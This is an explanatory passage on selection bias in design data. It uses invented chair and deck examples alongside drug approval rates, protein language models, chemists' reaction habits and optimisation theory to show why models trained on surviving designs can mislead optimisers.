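A load test is a simple case because it selects on the outcome itself, so ρ is 1. Suppose the maker keeps only chairs that hold 150 kg, and breaking loads for each leg thickness have a standard deviation of 20 kg. Thick-legged chairs average 190 kg, so nearly all of them pass, and the survivors average 191 kg. Thin-legged chairs average 130 kg, so only 16% pass. For them λ is about 1.5, and the survivors average 130 + 1.5 × 20, or about 160 kg. Thick legs actually add 60 kg of strength, but in the catalogue they seem to add only about 30 kg. A surrogate trained on these survivors would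 underestimate how much strength a chair loses when its legs are made thinner, even before an optimiser took the surrogate outside the range of the data.

In Heckman's correction, the analyst first models which cases get selected, using those with and without an observed outcome, and calculates λ for each case from that model. The analyst then adds λ as another explanatory variable when fitting the outcome. Heckman applied this to a 1967 survey of 1,735 married women aged 30 to 44, which also covered women without jobs. He found clear evidence of selection bias in the estimates of hours worked, but little in those of hourly wages. Selection can therefore distort one outcome while having little effect on another in the same data.

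He also describes a symptom of this selection. Among working women, having children may appear to affect wages even if it doesn't, because it affects whether a woman works. Similarly, a feature that helped a chair sell could seem to predict its breaking load even if the feature has nothing to do with strength.

Most design datasets don't allow the first step, which is to estimate the chance that a case is observed. Heckman calls a sample censored if the data can be used to make this estimate, and truncated if they can't. His survey was censored, because it described the women who had no wage. A catalogue of surviving chairs is truncated, because it has no rows for those that failed. Outside information about the chance of selection makes it possible to correct a truncated sample too. For example, a maker who had lost the failed chairs could still make a correction if they remembered how many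 of each kind had broken.

The correction also relies on assumptions about the shape of the data. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) concludes that controlling for selection bias in its model of female labour supply requires strong assumptions about functional form. In the chair example, someone who knew the 150 kg threshold and assumed a normal curve could reconstruct the missing lower part of the curve from the recorded upper part. They could not check the reconstructed part against the data, because the chairs that broke were not recorded.

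#### Recovering a relationship without assuming its shape

Bareinboim and colleagues study what can be learned from selected data by knowing only which variables influence which, without assuming normal distributions or linear relationships. They call a relationship recoverable if it is the same in any two populations that fit this knowledge and produce the same selected data. Let y be an outcome, such as breaking load, x a recorded feature, and S an indicator that equals 1 for designs in the dataset. They prove that P(y | x) is recoverable from the selected data alone if and only if y and S are independent given x.

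This condition holds if shops chose chairs only by leg thickness, since the chairs of each thickness are then a fair sample. It fails if a load test chose them. To prove that the condition is necessary, Bareinboim and colleagues construct pairs of populations that nobody can tell apart using selected data, however much they collect. Suppose half of one maker's chairs creak, regardless of leg thickness, and 90% of the quiet chairs but only 30% of the creaking ones enter its catalogue. Then 75% of the chairs in the catalogue are quiet. A second maker, 75% of whose chairs are quiet and whose catalogue takes a random sample, produces the same data. Using more rows or a larger model wouldn't help an analyst distinguish the two makers. Assigning leg thicknesses by coin toss wouldn't help either, because the filter acts afterwards.

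The theorem limits the first view, because modeling the survivors well is not enough to recover the filter. But it covers only methods that add no further assumptions, so it doesn't refute constraint inference. Scobee and Sastry add an assumption about which routes people would take if nothing stopped them, and their conclusions are as reliable as that assumption.

Outside data can replace some of the assumptions. Suppose there is a set of variables c that accounts for the selection, so that y and S are independent given x and c. If the dataset records c along with x and y, and someone knows how c is distributed for each x in the whole population, then

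P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S = 1) P(c | x), summed over c.

The first factor can be estimated from the survivors, but the second requires data from outside the dataset. Suppose shops chose chairs only by their wood and preferred oak. Among the thin-legged chairs in the catalogue, 90% of the oak ones and 40% of the pine ones last twenty years. The catalogue's thin-legged chairs are 80% oak, so 80% of them last. If old timber orders show that only half of the thin-legged prototypes were oak, the share of all thin-legged prototypes that last is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%.

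An optimiser needs a different number, because it chooses leg thickness itself instead of observing what makers chose. Makers may have attempted thin legs mainly when they had oak, but the optimiser sets the thickness regardless of the wood, so the weights should be each wood's share of all prototypes, P(c) instead of P(c | x). If only 30% of all prototypes were oak, the figure falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this version is valid if c accounts for the confounding as well as the selection. In this example, apart from any effect of the legs themselves, wood must be the only reason thin legs and long life went together.

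Later work still requires outside knowledge. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) uses the same definitions of recoverability, with and without external data. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias and Confounding* (2025) reviews a case in which the relationship can be recovered once researchers observe additional "privileged" information.

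These formulas help with a design dataset only if it records the variable that accounts for the selection. For the decks, that variable is stiffness, which the dataset does not record. Every deck in it also has the same wind-test result, so it cannot show how pass rates vary with weight. Pass rates obtained elsewhere would show how heavy and light decks fared under the old practice, but they would not apply to a deck filled with ballast. To predict how the optimiser's decks will fare, engineers need to know how stiffness affects passing and how many of the new decks are stiff. If they already know that stiff decks pass 95% of the time and flexible ones 10%, measuring the stiffness of twenty new decks would give a better estimate of the pass rate than the recorded weights of 10,000 old ones.

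## Evidence from drugs, proteins and chemical reactions

In real datasets, as in the invented examples of decks and chairs, the recorded description may determine the property that the filter acted on, correlate with it only because of designers' habits, or contain no information about it. Drugs provide examples of all three. Chemists usually store a drug as a molecular string, a line of text that lists the molecule's atoms and how they connect. For example, the string for ethanol is CCO.

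### How much the filter removes

Most drug candidates that reach human trials never become drugs. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate a molecule and how their bodies absorb and break it down. Phase 2 tests whether it helps patients, and phase 3 repeats that test on many more patients. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, cite a 10% benchmark for success in clinical development from earlier analyses, but criticise those analyses' methods and narrow time frames. IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* puts the rate for 2023 at 10.8%, the highest since 2018. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that success rates held steady in 2025.

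Other counts are lower. For 2011 to 2020, CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* reports that 5.7% of conventional small molecules and 9.1% of biologics (large molecules such as antibodies) went on to US approval. A dataset of approved drugs therefore lacks at least nine in ten of the molecules that companies tested in people, as well as everything that failed in the laboratory or in animals.

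The success rate also depends on the disease. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. If companies tried equal numbers of molecules for blood and respiratory disorders, about four times as many would be approved for blood disorders. The molecular string does not record the disease. A prior learned from the approved drugs would favour structures typical of those for blood disorders, although the difference in success rates may come from how well doctors understand the diseases.

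### The rule of five

In 1997 Christopher Lipinski and three colleagues at Pfizer used drug candidates that had survived early testing to work out which molecules the body absorbs when someone swallows them. They had no absorption measurements for most known drugs, so they took a large commercial index of drugs and kept about 2,200 compounds that had an official generic name. Companies usually apply for such a name around the start of phase 2 trials, and the team assumed that most molecules with very poor solubility or absorption had dropped out by then.

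They found that only about a tenth of these compounds lay beyond each of four limits:

- a molecular weight of 500
- a calculated log P of 5, which means that the molecule dissolves 100,000 times better in an oily liquid than in water
- 5 hydrogen-bond donors, counted as the NH and OH groups
- 10 hydrogen-bond acceptors, counted as the nitrogen and oxygen atoms

All four numbers are multiples of five, hence the name. A molecule that breaks two of the limits is likely to be poorly absorbed.

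The counts alone could not justify this rule, because chemists might have made few heavy molecules. Lipinski and his colleagues also relied on physical chemistry. A molecule has to leave water to cross the fatty membrane of the gut, and its hydrogen bonds with the water make that harder. They listed exceptions, mainly drugs that the body's transport proteins carry across the membrane.

Later approvals show that the body can absorb some drugs that exceed the limits. Venetoclax, a leukaemia drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2016, has a molecular weight of 868 and 14 nitrogen and oxygen atoms, yet patients take it as a tablet. They also take ledipasvir, a hepatitis C drug from 2014 with a molecular weight of 889, as a tablet. Other new drugs don't have to be absorbed from the gut because patients don't swallow them. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* counts 12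 biologics among the 46 drugs the FDA approved that year, and the other 34 include peptides (short chains of amino acids) and oligonucleotides (short chains of DNA or RNA units). Patients receive most drugs of these kinds by injection.

A model fitted to the compounds of 1997 would have captured a real physical tendency, but where it drew the boundary would have depended partly on what chemists had tried. The rule may also have made later data harder to interpret, because once companies used it to decide which molecules to make, heavy molecules became rarer in their records whether or not they would have failed.

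### A heart-rhythm risk and a new crystal

Terfenadine, a hay fever drug, went on sale in the United States in 1985. The liver normally converts almost all of it into fexofenadine before it reaches the heart. But some antibiotics and antifungal drugs block the liver enzyme responsible. In patients who also took one of these drugs, terfenadine built up in the blood and blocked a potassium channel that heart muscle needs to reset after each beat. Some of these patients died of abnormal heart rhythms. Terfenadine left the US market in early 1998.

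A molecule's structure determines how strongly it blocks that channel, so the molecular string contains the relevant information. But in the 1980s no drug dataset recorded channel blocking, and terfenadine was included as a success. A model trained on those datasets would have treated it as an example to follow. The rule of five would not have ruled out terfenadine, which breaks at most one of its limits. Checking for resemblance to safe drugs would not have helped either. Fexofenadine differs from terfenadine only in having an acid group in place of one methyl group, yet it hardly blocks the channel and is still on sale.

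This omission can be repaired, because laboratories now routinely measure channel blocking, and a surrogate trained on those measurements can estimate it from the string. But the string does not include information about other medicines the patient takes, so even a perfect prediction of channel blocking would not be enough to predict the number of deaths.

Abbott sold the HIV drug ritonavir in capsules in which it was already dissolved, because the body absorbs hardly any of it from a solid. When the capsules launched in 1996, Abbott knew of only one crystal form of the drug. In 1998 some capsules began to fail a routine dissolution test. The drug was coming out of solution because its molecules had started to pack into a second crystal form, which was more stable and much less soluble. Abbott had to withdraw the capsules, and patients switched to a liquid until the company had developed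 a new version.

Both crystals have the same molecular string, which doesn't record the crystal form, so a model that receives only the string must make the same prediction for both, however many drugs it was trained on. The molecule's structure limits which crystals are possible, and chemists can try to calculate them, but which one appears in a factory also depends on solvents, impurities and stray crystals that act as seeds.

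Ritonavir also shows how working around one filter can replace it with another. Its molecular weight of 721 and its 11 nitrogen and oxygen atoms exceed two of Lipinski's limits, and it was indeed hard to absorb. Abbott solved that problem by dissolving the drug, but its success then depended on its staying dissolved.

### Molecules from AI companies

Recent clinical results give a rough test of which constraints models learn. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that molecules from companies built around AI succeeded in 80% to 90% of phase 1 trials but in only about 40% of phase 2 trials. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives historical rates of 40% to 65% for phase 1 and about 40% for phase 2. Phase 1 success depends largely on the molecule, and the models seem to have learned what makes a molecule behave well in the body. Phase 2 success depends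 on whether acting on the chosen target helps against the disease, which a molecule's structure does not determine.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because fewer than 80 such molecules had entered trials, and they were not a random sample. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also describes an objection by Bender and colleagues that most of these programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. If so, the phase 1 result mainly shows that molecules similar to earlier drugs tend to be safer. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports increased success rates among AI-driven programmes, but the increase could come from models that learned to avoid toxicity or from companies that chose easier problems. Comparing AI-designed and conventional molecules for the same targets could distinguish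 between these explanations.

### Why a protein's likelihood predicts its fitness

Proteins have gone through a much longer series of tests during evolution. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and mutations that stop it working tend to disappear because the organisms that carry them leave fewer descendants. A protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids in millions of surviving sequences, which lets it assign a likelihood to any sequence. Researchers judge a mutation by comparing the likelihoods of the sequence with and without it. This method needs no measurements of failed proteins, and it works surprisingly well. According to *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025), researchers have confirmed that likelihood is statistically related to measured fitness for proteins, DNA and RNA, though with important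 caveats.

Weinstein, Amin and colleagues (2022), in *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness*, examine why it works. In standard models of a population that evolves for a very long time, the probability of finding sequence x approaches

p∞(x) = e^(βf(x)) / Z,

where f(x) is the logarithm of the sequence's fitness, β is a positive constant, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an original sequence x and a mutant x′, Z cancels:

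log p∞(x′) − log p∞(x) = β[f(x′) − f(x)].

If this held for the recorded sequences, a model that learned their distribution exactly would also have learned fitness, up to a scale. This would be the best case for the view that survivors contain information about the selection they passed through.

But the formula requires each recorded sequence to have evolved long enough to lose all trace of its ancestors, and real sequences are related. Suppose 900 of 1,000 related proteins have the amino acid leucine at some position and 100 have valine. Leucine may work better there, or the two may work equally well and the 900 may descend from one ancestor that happened to have leucine.

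More sequences would not determine the true fitness. Weinstein and colleagues assume only that the order of the sequences carries no information, which is reasonable when all of them come from organisms alive today. De Finetti's theorem then implies that an infinite collection of such sequences looks exactly like independent draws from some distribution p₀, whatever family tree produced it. An alternative fitness, f̃(x) = log p₀(x)/β, therefore explains the same data with no family history. No one can distinguish the true fitness from this alternative using sequences alone, just as no one could distinguish two populations using Bareinboim and colleagues' selected data.

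### Why a less accurate model can be better

If the recorded distribution mixes fitness with ancestry, it is puzzling that protein models predict fitness at all. Weinstein and colleagues favour the explanation that the models are too simple to reproduce the data exactly, and that their errors happen to remove some of the effect of ancestry.

Suppose a protein acquires two harmless mutations, first A and later B in a descendant that already has A. A third of living species now have neither mutation, a third have only A, and a third have both, so none has B alone. A perfect model of the data gives B alone a probability of zero, as if it were lethal. A crude model that treats the two positions as independent multiplies the third of sequences that lack A by the third that have B, and gives B alone a probability of 11%. That is wrong as a description of which sequences exist, but it is consistent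 with B alone being harmless.

The crude model succeeds here because the two mutations act independently. If B were harmful without A, the gap would be real and the perfect model would be right. Weinstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a broad class of models. If a model can represent the fitness distribution more closely than it can represent the data, then after fitting to the data it will be closer to the fitness distribution than the data are.

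They then tested whether this happens in practice. Nobody knows the true distribution of a protein family, so they estimated it with a very flexible statistical model, which converges to the true distribution as sequences accumulate and also gives a range of plausible distributions. They compared its fitness predictions with those of three simpler models. One treats each position independently, and the other two are the neural networks EVE and Wavenet. Across 37 sets of laboratory measurements, the position-by-position model and EVE each clearly beat the flexible model in 35, and Wavenet clearly beat it in 36. The results were less decisive for predicting which mutations cause disease in 97 human genes, each of which had only a handful of known cases. The position-by-position model clearly beat the flexible model in 31 genes and clearly lost to it in 5, while EVE clearly won in 46 and lost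 in 4.

The flexible model predicted unseen sequences better than Wavenet in 27 of the 37 cases and about equally well in the rest, which suggests that it had not simply learned too little from limited data. When the researchers gradually relaxed a neural network towards the flexible model, it predicted the sequences better but fitness worse.

Protein models therefore learn real constraints from sequences that survived natural selection, which strongly supports the first view. But they also learn patterns that come from the sequences' shared ancestry, and they learn more of these patterns as they fit the data more closely.

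### Species bias and larger models

Human choices as well as evolution shape which proteins appear in the databases, because biologists have sequenced some organisms far more than others. In *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life*, Ding and Steinhardt (2024) found that these models give systematically higher likelihoods to proteins from certain species, whatever the protein. They traced this largely to how often each species appears in the databases. According to a summary by Valence Labs, species accounts for 26% to 69% of the variation in likelihood after controlling for protein type, depending on the model.

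This bias does less harm when a researcher compares two versions of one protein than when an algorithm searches for high-likelihood sequences. Such a search can drift towards the versions found in well-studied species. The summary lists the special adaptations of organisms that live in extreme conditions as a particular concern. An enzyme from a hot spring may receive a low likelihood because of the changes that let it survive there.

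Larger models have not reliably solved this. According to Weinstein and colleagues, the developers of ProGen2, a family of protein language models, found in 2022 that models beyond a certain size predicted sequences better but fitness worse. *Evaluating Pretrained Protein Language Model Embeddings as Proxies for Functional Similarity* (2025) suggests that small models may avoid some of the bias because they lack the capacity to memorise over-represented families. It also cites evidence that correcting for the sequences' family tree broadly improves predictions about mutations. This correction, like Wald's, uses knowledge of how the data came about.

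The effect of model size can vary even within one group of proteins, such as those of viruses. *Beyond Nativeness* (2026) examined viral proteins, which the databases under-represent, in several versions of the ESM protein models. The models' internal representations place them between ordinary cellular proteins and random strings of amino acids. In larger models this spread shrinks, but by different amounts for different virus families. A viral protein is no closer to failure than a cellular one, so its position reflects how well the model has learned such sequences. The experiment tested how models represent and reconstruct proteins, not whether larger models better predict the effects of viral mutations.

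### Chemists' choice of ingredients

Drugs and proteins are filtered out of datasets partly because some of them really fail. In chemical reactions, a strong pattern in the data can come almost entirely from chemists' habits. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied crystals that chemists grow by heating metal compounds in water with an amine, a nitrogen-containing molecule that shapes the crystal. A public database held 5,010 such structures, made with 415 amines. Seventy of the amines, or 17%, appeared in 79% of the structures.

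Jia and colleagues tested whether amines are unpopular or missing from the database because they work badly. They chose 55 amines that any laboratory could buy at similar prices, of which 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 did not appear in the database. They ran about ten reactions with each, 548 in all, and chose the acidity and the amount of amine at random around values from the literature. At least one reaction gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that chemists preferred the popular amines because they worked better.

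The researchers also had three years of notebooks from their own laboratory, which recorded 557 reactions, both failures and successes. Nearly all of them used a pH of 8, the value in the first published report, but the random experiments succeeded over a wide range of pH.

To find out whether a model inherits these habits, Jia and colleagues trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones, using the same 37 amines in both. They tested the best model from each set on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines.

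| | Trained on human choices | Trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Successful reactions identified | 46% | 85% |

Only 41 of the 110 test reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on human choices did little better. The two models disagreed on 23 reactions, and the human-trained model predicted failure for all 23 and was wrong on 16. It did worse because people had tried too narrow a range of conditions, not because failures were missing from its training set, which already included them.

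The comparison does favour the random training set, because the researchers also chose the test conditions at random. They also ran reactions that only one of the models predicted would succeed. For the two amines where both models made such predictions, the human-trained model did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 against 12 in 20. But the human-trained model, limited by the habits reflected in its training data, proposed nothing new for six other amines. The randomly trained model did, and at least one of its proposed reactions worked for each.

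Reactants and methods are sometimes popular because they work. Jia and colleagues mention that 36% of entries in a protein structure database report crystals grown with polyethylene glycol, while its true success rate is 59%. Chemists who prefer it are right, and could even use it more. Nobody could tell from the database alone that this preference is justified and the preference for certain amines isn't.

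### Models that predict what chemists usually do

Drug chemists often use the Suzuki coupling, a reaction that joins two carbon-based fragments using palladium. They have published thousands of examples, each with a solvent and a base that worked. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) tested whether models trained on more than 10,000 of these examples could predict which solvent and base suit a new pair of fragments. They compared the models with a simple rule, which was to choose the most popular solvent and base whatever the fragments.

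The rule matched the published base in 77% of cases, and Beker and colleagues' best simple neural network did so in 81%. For solvents, which they sorted into six groups, the rule scored 30% and the network 52%. When each could name three solvent groups, the gap narrowed to 76% against 81%. More elaborate networks did no better. Beker and colleagues conclude that the models offer little beyond popularity. That somewhat understates the first solvent result, where the network had evidently learned something about which solvents chemists use with which fragments. But the score measures agreement with what chemists did, and even a perfect score would not show that the chemists had chosen well.

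Beker and colleagues found 316 pairs of published reactions that joined the same fragments under different conditions, with yields at least ten percentage points apart. Random guessing would identify the higher-yielding conditions in about half of the pairs. Choosing the more popular conditions was correct in 44%, and three models from earlier studies were correct in 35%, 47% and 51%.

Predictions of the yield itself were no more useful. The models that Beker and colleagues built were off by about 16 percentage points on average, and guessing the average yield of 77% for every reaction gave about the same error. The models also predicted a difference of only 5 to 10 points between the best and worst conditions, while experiments show 20 to 30. A chemist who used such a model to choose a solvent would mostly get the usual one.

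*Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes chemists' preference for familiar conditions as a rational way to make a reaction likely to succeed. A chemist who needs a compound has no reason to try a dozen worse solvents just to record the results. But without those attempts, a model can't learn whether the usual solvent is the best one or merely good enough.

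Beker and colleagues want robots to repeat reactions under many conditions and record all the results. Large programmes of this kind now exist, but the reactions they test are also a selected sample. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* (2026) draws on 66,000 experiments, most of them on difficult reactions that chemists had submitted after their own first attempt failed. Reactions that work under standard conditions seldom reached the programme, so a standard solvent can look worse in this dataset than it is.

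## Why learned correlations fail when an optimiser leaves the data

Beker and colleagues' models of chemical yield were off by about 16 percentage points on average. That figure is a fair guide to the error when a chemist picks a reaction for some other reason and then looks up its predicted yield, but a poor one when a program searches thousands of conditions and the chemist runs the one with the highest prediction. Some conditions rank highest because they are good and others because the model overrates them, so the highest prediction is usually too high.

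*Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes a dilemma in protein design. To find a protein with properties that no known protein has, an algorithm must search away from the training data, where a learned model is least trustworthy. Designing a protein that melts one degree above the current record requires a little extrapolation, while designing one that catalyses an entirely new reaction requires a great deal.

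### How a search selects errors

Suppose the furniture maker has a surrogate that predicts breaking loads. Familiar chairs, those like the ones in the catalogue, hold 150 kg on average and unfamiliar chairs hold 130 kg, with a standard deviation of 20 kg in both groups. The surrogate's errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 5 kg for familiar chairs and 30 kg for unfamiliar ones. If the maker checks the surrogate on catalogue chairs held back from training, the typical error will be about 5 kg, and the check won't reveal the larger errors on unfamiliar chairs.

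An optimiser now scores equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar chairs and picks the highest prediction. If loads and errors are independent and normally distributed, the top-scoring chair of each kind will on average look like this:

| Chairs scored of each kind | Familiar, predicted | Familiar, actual | Unfamiliar, predicted | Unfamiliar, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 kg | 150 kg | 130 kg | 130 kg |
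| 10 | 182 kg | 180 kg | 185 kg | 147 kg |
| 100 | 202 kg | 199 kg | 220 kg | 158 kg |
| 1,000 | 217 kg | 213 kg | 247 kg | 166 kg |

With a thousand chairs of each kind, the optimiser will typically choose an unfamiliar chair that is predicted to hold 247 kg but actually holds 166 kg over a familiar chair that holds 213 kg. The surrogate makes larger errors on unfamiliar chairs, so its largest overestimates are also for those chairs, even though it isn't biased towards them. A longer search makes the optimiser more likely to choose an unfamiliar chair.

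Write μ for the average load in a group, τ for the standard deviation of the loads and σ for that of the errors. A chair with a predicted load of p then has an expected actual load of

μ + (p − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The fraction is the share of the predicted advantage that is real, which is 94% for familiar chairs but only 31% for unfamiliar ones. If more measurements of unfamiliar chairs reduced σ from 30 kg to 10 kg, the share would rise to 80%, and the highest predicted load among a thousand unfamiliar chairs would be about 202 kg. The optimiser would then usually choose the familiar chair, as it should.

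But suppose chairs must also resist a lit cigarette, and neither the spreadsheet nor the objective includes this test. If 40% of unfamiliar chairs contain a foam that burns, and the foam has no effect on strength, then 40% of the unfamiliar chairs the optimiser picks will burn, whether σ is 30 kg, 10 kg or zero. The share could be even higher if the optimiser selects for light chairs and the foam is light.

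An optimiser can fail because of an error in the recorded objective, which better data and methods reduce, or because a constraint is missing from both the data and the objective. Most research on optimising with surrogates concerns errors in the recorded objective.

### Proxies that fail at extremes and proxies that were never causes

Goodhart's law is commonly stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this happens. The selection of errors in the chair example is the kind they call regressional. Two other variants, extremal and causal failure, matter more for designs unlike the recorded ones.

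In an extremal failure, the relation between the proxy and the goal changes outside the observed range. Suppose past chairs had two to four screws in each joint, and more screws made the joint stronger. An optimiser that extends this trend might propose fifteen screws, which would split the wood. The bridges that engineers built with longer spans than earlier ones failed in this way.

In a causal failure, the proxy was correlated with the goal but did not cause it. Suppose the maker put brass nameplates on its expensive chairs, which were also stronger. The surrogate would learn that nameplates predict high breaking loads, and an optimiser could raise a cheap chair's score by adding a nameplate. The deck that an optimiser filled with ballast to make it heavy is another example.

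A designer can get some warning of an extremal failure by measuring how far a design is from the recorded ones, as fifteen screws are from four. That distance may not reveal a causal failure, because a chair with a nameplate can be close to the recorded chairs in every column. More rows from the same catalogue wouldn't help, because they would contain the same correlation. To detect the failure, the maker would have to fit nameplates to some cheap chairs and test those chairs until they break.

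Fannjiang and Listgarten write that the problems caused by leaving the data disappear to the extent that a model captures the true causal mechanism, but they think nobody ever has the true causal model in practice. As a partial remedy, they suggest building in knowledge from outside the training data. For proteins, this could be the finding that most of a property usually comes from the separate effects of single positions, with few interactions that involve many positions at once. A physics-based model may be less accurate than a learned one near the data, but its accuracy should be about the same everywhere. A surrogate for chairs could similarly include the formula for the load at which a slender leg buckles.

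Even the recorded objective can be a proxy. A laboratory can measure an enzyme's activity directly for a few dozen to a few thousand variants. To cover hundreds of thousands, it can put the variants into cells that need the enzyme's product to survive, and count the cells that multiply. But other factors also affect how fast cells multiply, so the counts are a biased measure of activity. An optimiser trained on them will favour whatever helps the cells multiply. More data of the same kind would make its predictions of cell growth more accurate without removing this bias.

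### Objectives that can be learned but not optimised from samples

A surrogate can fail to lead an optimiser to a good design, however small its average error. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) prove this in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* for a simple kind of objective called a coverage function.

Suppose an engineer can attach k sensors to a bridge, choosing from n possible positions. Each sensor monitors certain joints, and some joints matter more than others. The value f(S) of a set of sensors S is the total importance of the joints that at least one of them monitors. The engineer doesn't know f, but has records of many past sets and their values.

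The engineer can learn this objective from a number of samples polynomial in n, by fitting a surrogate that is close to the true value for nearly all sets drawn from the same distribution as the samples. If the engineer can look up the value of any set, they can also optimise the objective by repeatedly adding the sensor that helps most, which guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

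The maximum coverage theorem concerns an engineer who has only the samples. It states that no algorithm can guarantee a share of the best value greater than

2^(−Ω(√log n)),

using polynomially many samples from any distribution. The symbol Ω means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to √log n, so the guaranteed share falls towards zero as n increases, though slowly. This form of the theorem limits the number of joints to a power of n. Without that limit, the bound is close to n^(−1/5), or about a tenth for 100,000 positions if we ignore constant factors. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the samples don't contain the necessary information.

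To prove this, Balkanski and colleagues divide a small share of the positions into groups of k. In the one good group, the sensors watch mostly different joints, so the whole group watches many joints. In each of the other groups, the bad ones, the sensors overlap so much that all k together watch little more than a few of them do. The researchers arrange the overlaps so that a few sensors from the good group have exactly the same value as the same number from a bad group. The remaining positions hold masking sensors. A few of these add little, but a large number together watch everything the other sensors watch.

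A small sample almost certainly contains only a few sensors from each group, and a large sample almost certainly contains enough masking sensors to cover everything. In either case, the sample's value does not depend on which group is good. The engineer may be able to work out which positions belong together, but can only guess which group is good. A surrogate that treated all the groups alike would predict nearly every recorded value correctly. It would be wrong about sets taken mainly from one group, which include the best set but almost never occur in the samples.

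The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show that real chairs or proteins behave like these sensors. Balkanski and colleagues also identify objectives that people can optimise from samples. If each part adds a fixed amount to the total and the samples include parts independently, a part's contribution is the difference in average value between samples with it and samples without it. Samples become less useful for optimisation as parts interact more. The curvature c measures the share of a part's contribution that can disappear when other parts are present, from 0 for none to 1 for all. For the coverage-like objectives they consider, the best possible guarantee from such samples is (1 − c)/(1 + c − c²) of the optimal value, which is 83% when c is 0.1 and 40% when c is 0.5. Engineers can therefore apply lessons from old designs to new combinations most reliably when the parts contribute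 separately.

Optimising from data can fail even when the objective is simple and smooth. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a result by Balkanski and Singer on convex functions, for which every local minimum is also a global one, and which are among the easiest functions to minimise when known. Even for a learnable class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee a value much closer than 0.5 to the minimum from polynomially many samples.

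More detailed records sometimes help. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) considers samples that show which joints the sensors covered as well as the total value. An algorithm can then guarantee a constant fraction of the best value for some sample distributions, but not all. A chair maker could similarly record which joint gave way as well as the breaking load.

The theorem supports the case for rerunning tests, because an engineer who can measure new sets regains the 63% guarantee. It also assumes that every sample includes the true value of the objective. An engineer whose records omit a constraint is in a worse position, because no sample contains that constraint's value.

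### Prediction intervals for designs that a model helped to choose

Design violates the assumptions behind standard methods for estimating how large a surrogate's errors might be. These methods assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, or at least that the new cases don't depend on the data used to fit the model.

Suppose an engineer has a dataset D of past designs x, drawn from a distribution p(x), with outcomes y drawn from P(y | x). The engineer fits a model to D and uses it to propose new designs, which come from a different distribution p_D(x). This distribution depends on D, since a slightly different batch of past designs would have led to a different model and different proposals. The relation P(y | x) stays the same. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this *feedback covariate shift* in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. Fannjiang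 and Listgarten point out a circular problem. Engineers could fit the model to be accurate on the new designs if they knew what those would be, but they don't know until they have fitted the model. One response is to refit the model repeatedly during the search.

Conformal prediction builds prediction intervals from past errors. Suppose a surrogate has predicted the loads of 99 chairs held back from training. If the next chair comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, whatever the model. An interval that extends on either side of the prediction by the 90th smallest of the 99 errors will contain the true load at least 90% of the time.

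For designs that a model helped to choose, Fannjiang and colleagues weight the past errors by

w(x) = p_D(x) / p(x),

which is how much more often the optimiser proposes a design than past practice did. Suppose 90 of 100 past chairs had thick legs, but the optimiser proposes thin legs 90% of the time. Each thin-legged chair then gets a weight of 9 and each thick-legged one a weight of 1/9, so ten thin-legged chairs carry 90% of the total weight. By a standard formula, the 100 weighted chairs contain about as much information as 12 unweighted ones.

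The full method also accounts for the dependence between the data and the proposals. For each possible outcome of the new design, it adds the design with that outcome to the dataset, then leaves out each past design in turn, refits the model and recalculates the weights. The interval consists of the outcomes for which the new design's error is not unusually large. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the interval contains the true outcome with at least the chosen probability, for any model and any amount of data.

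They applied the method to fluorescent proteins that vary at 13 positions, with two possible amino acids at each. A laboratory had measured all 8,192 combinations, so the researchers could look up the brightness of any protein that their algorithm proposed. They trained models on 96 to 384 of the proteins and proposed new ones with a probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness). With λ at 6, the highest value they tried, a protein with a predicted brightness 0.5 units higher than another's is about 20 times as likely to be chosen. Raising λ yields proteins with better predictions, but those predictions also tend to be less certain. The intervals help an engineer decide how high to set λ.

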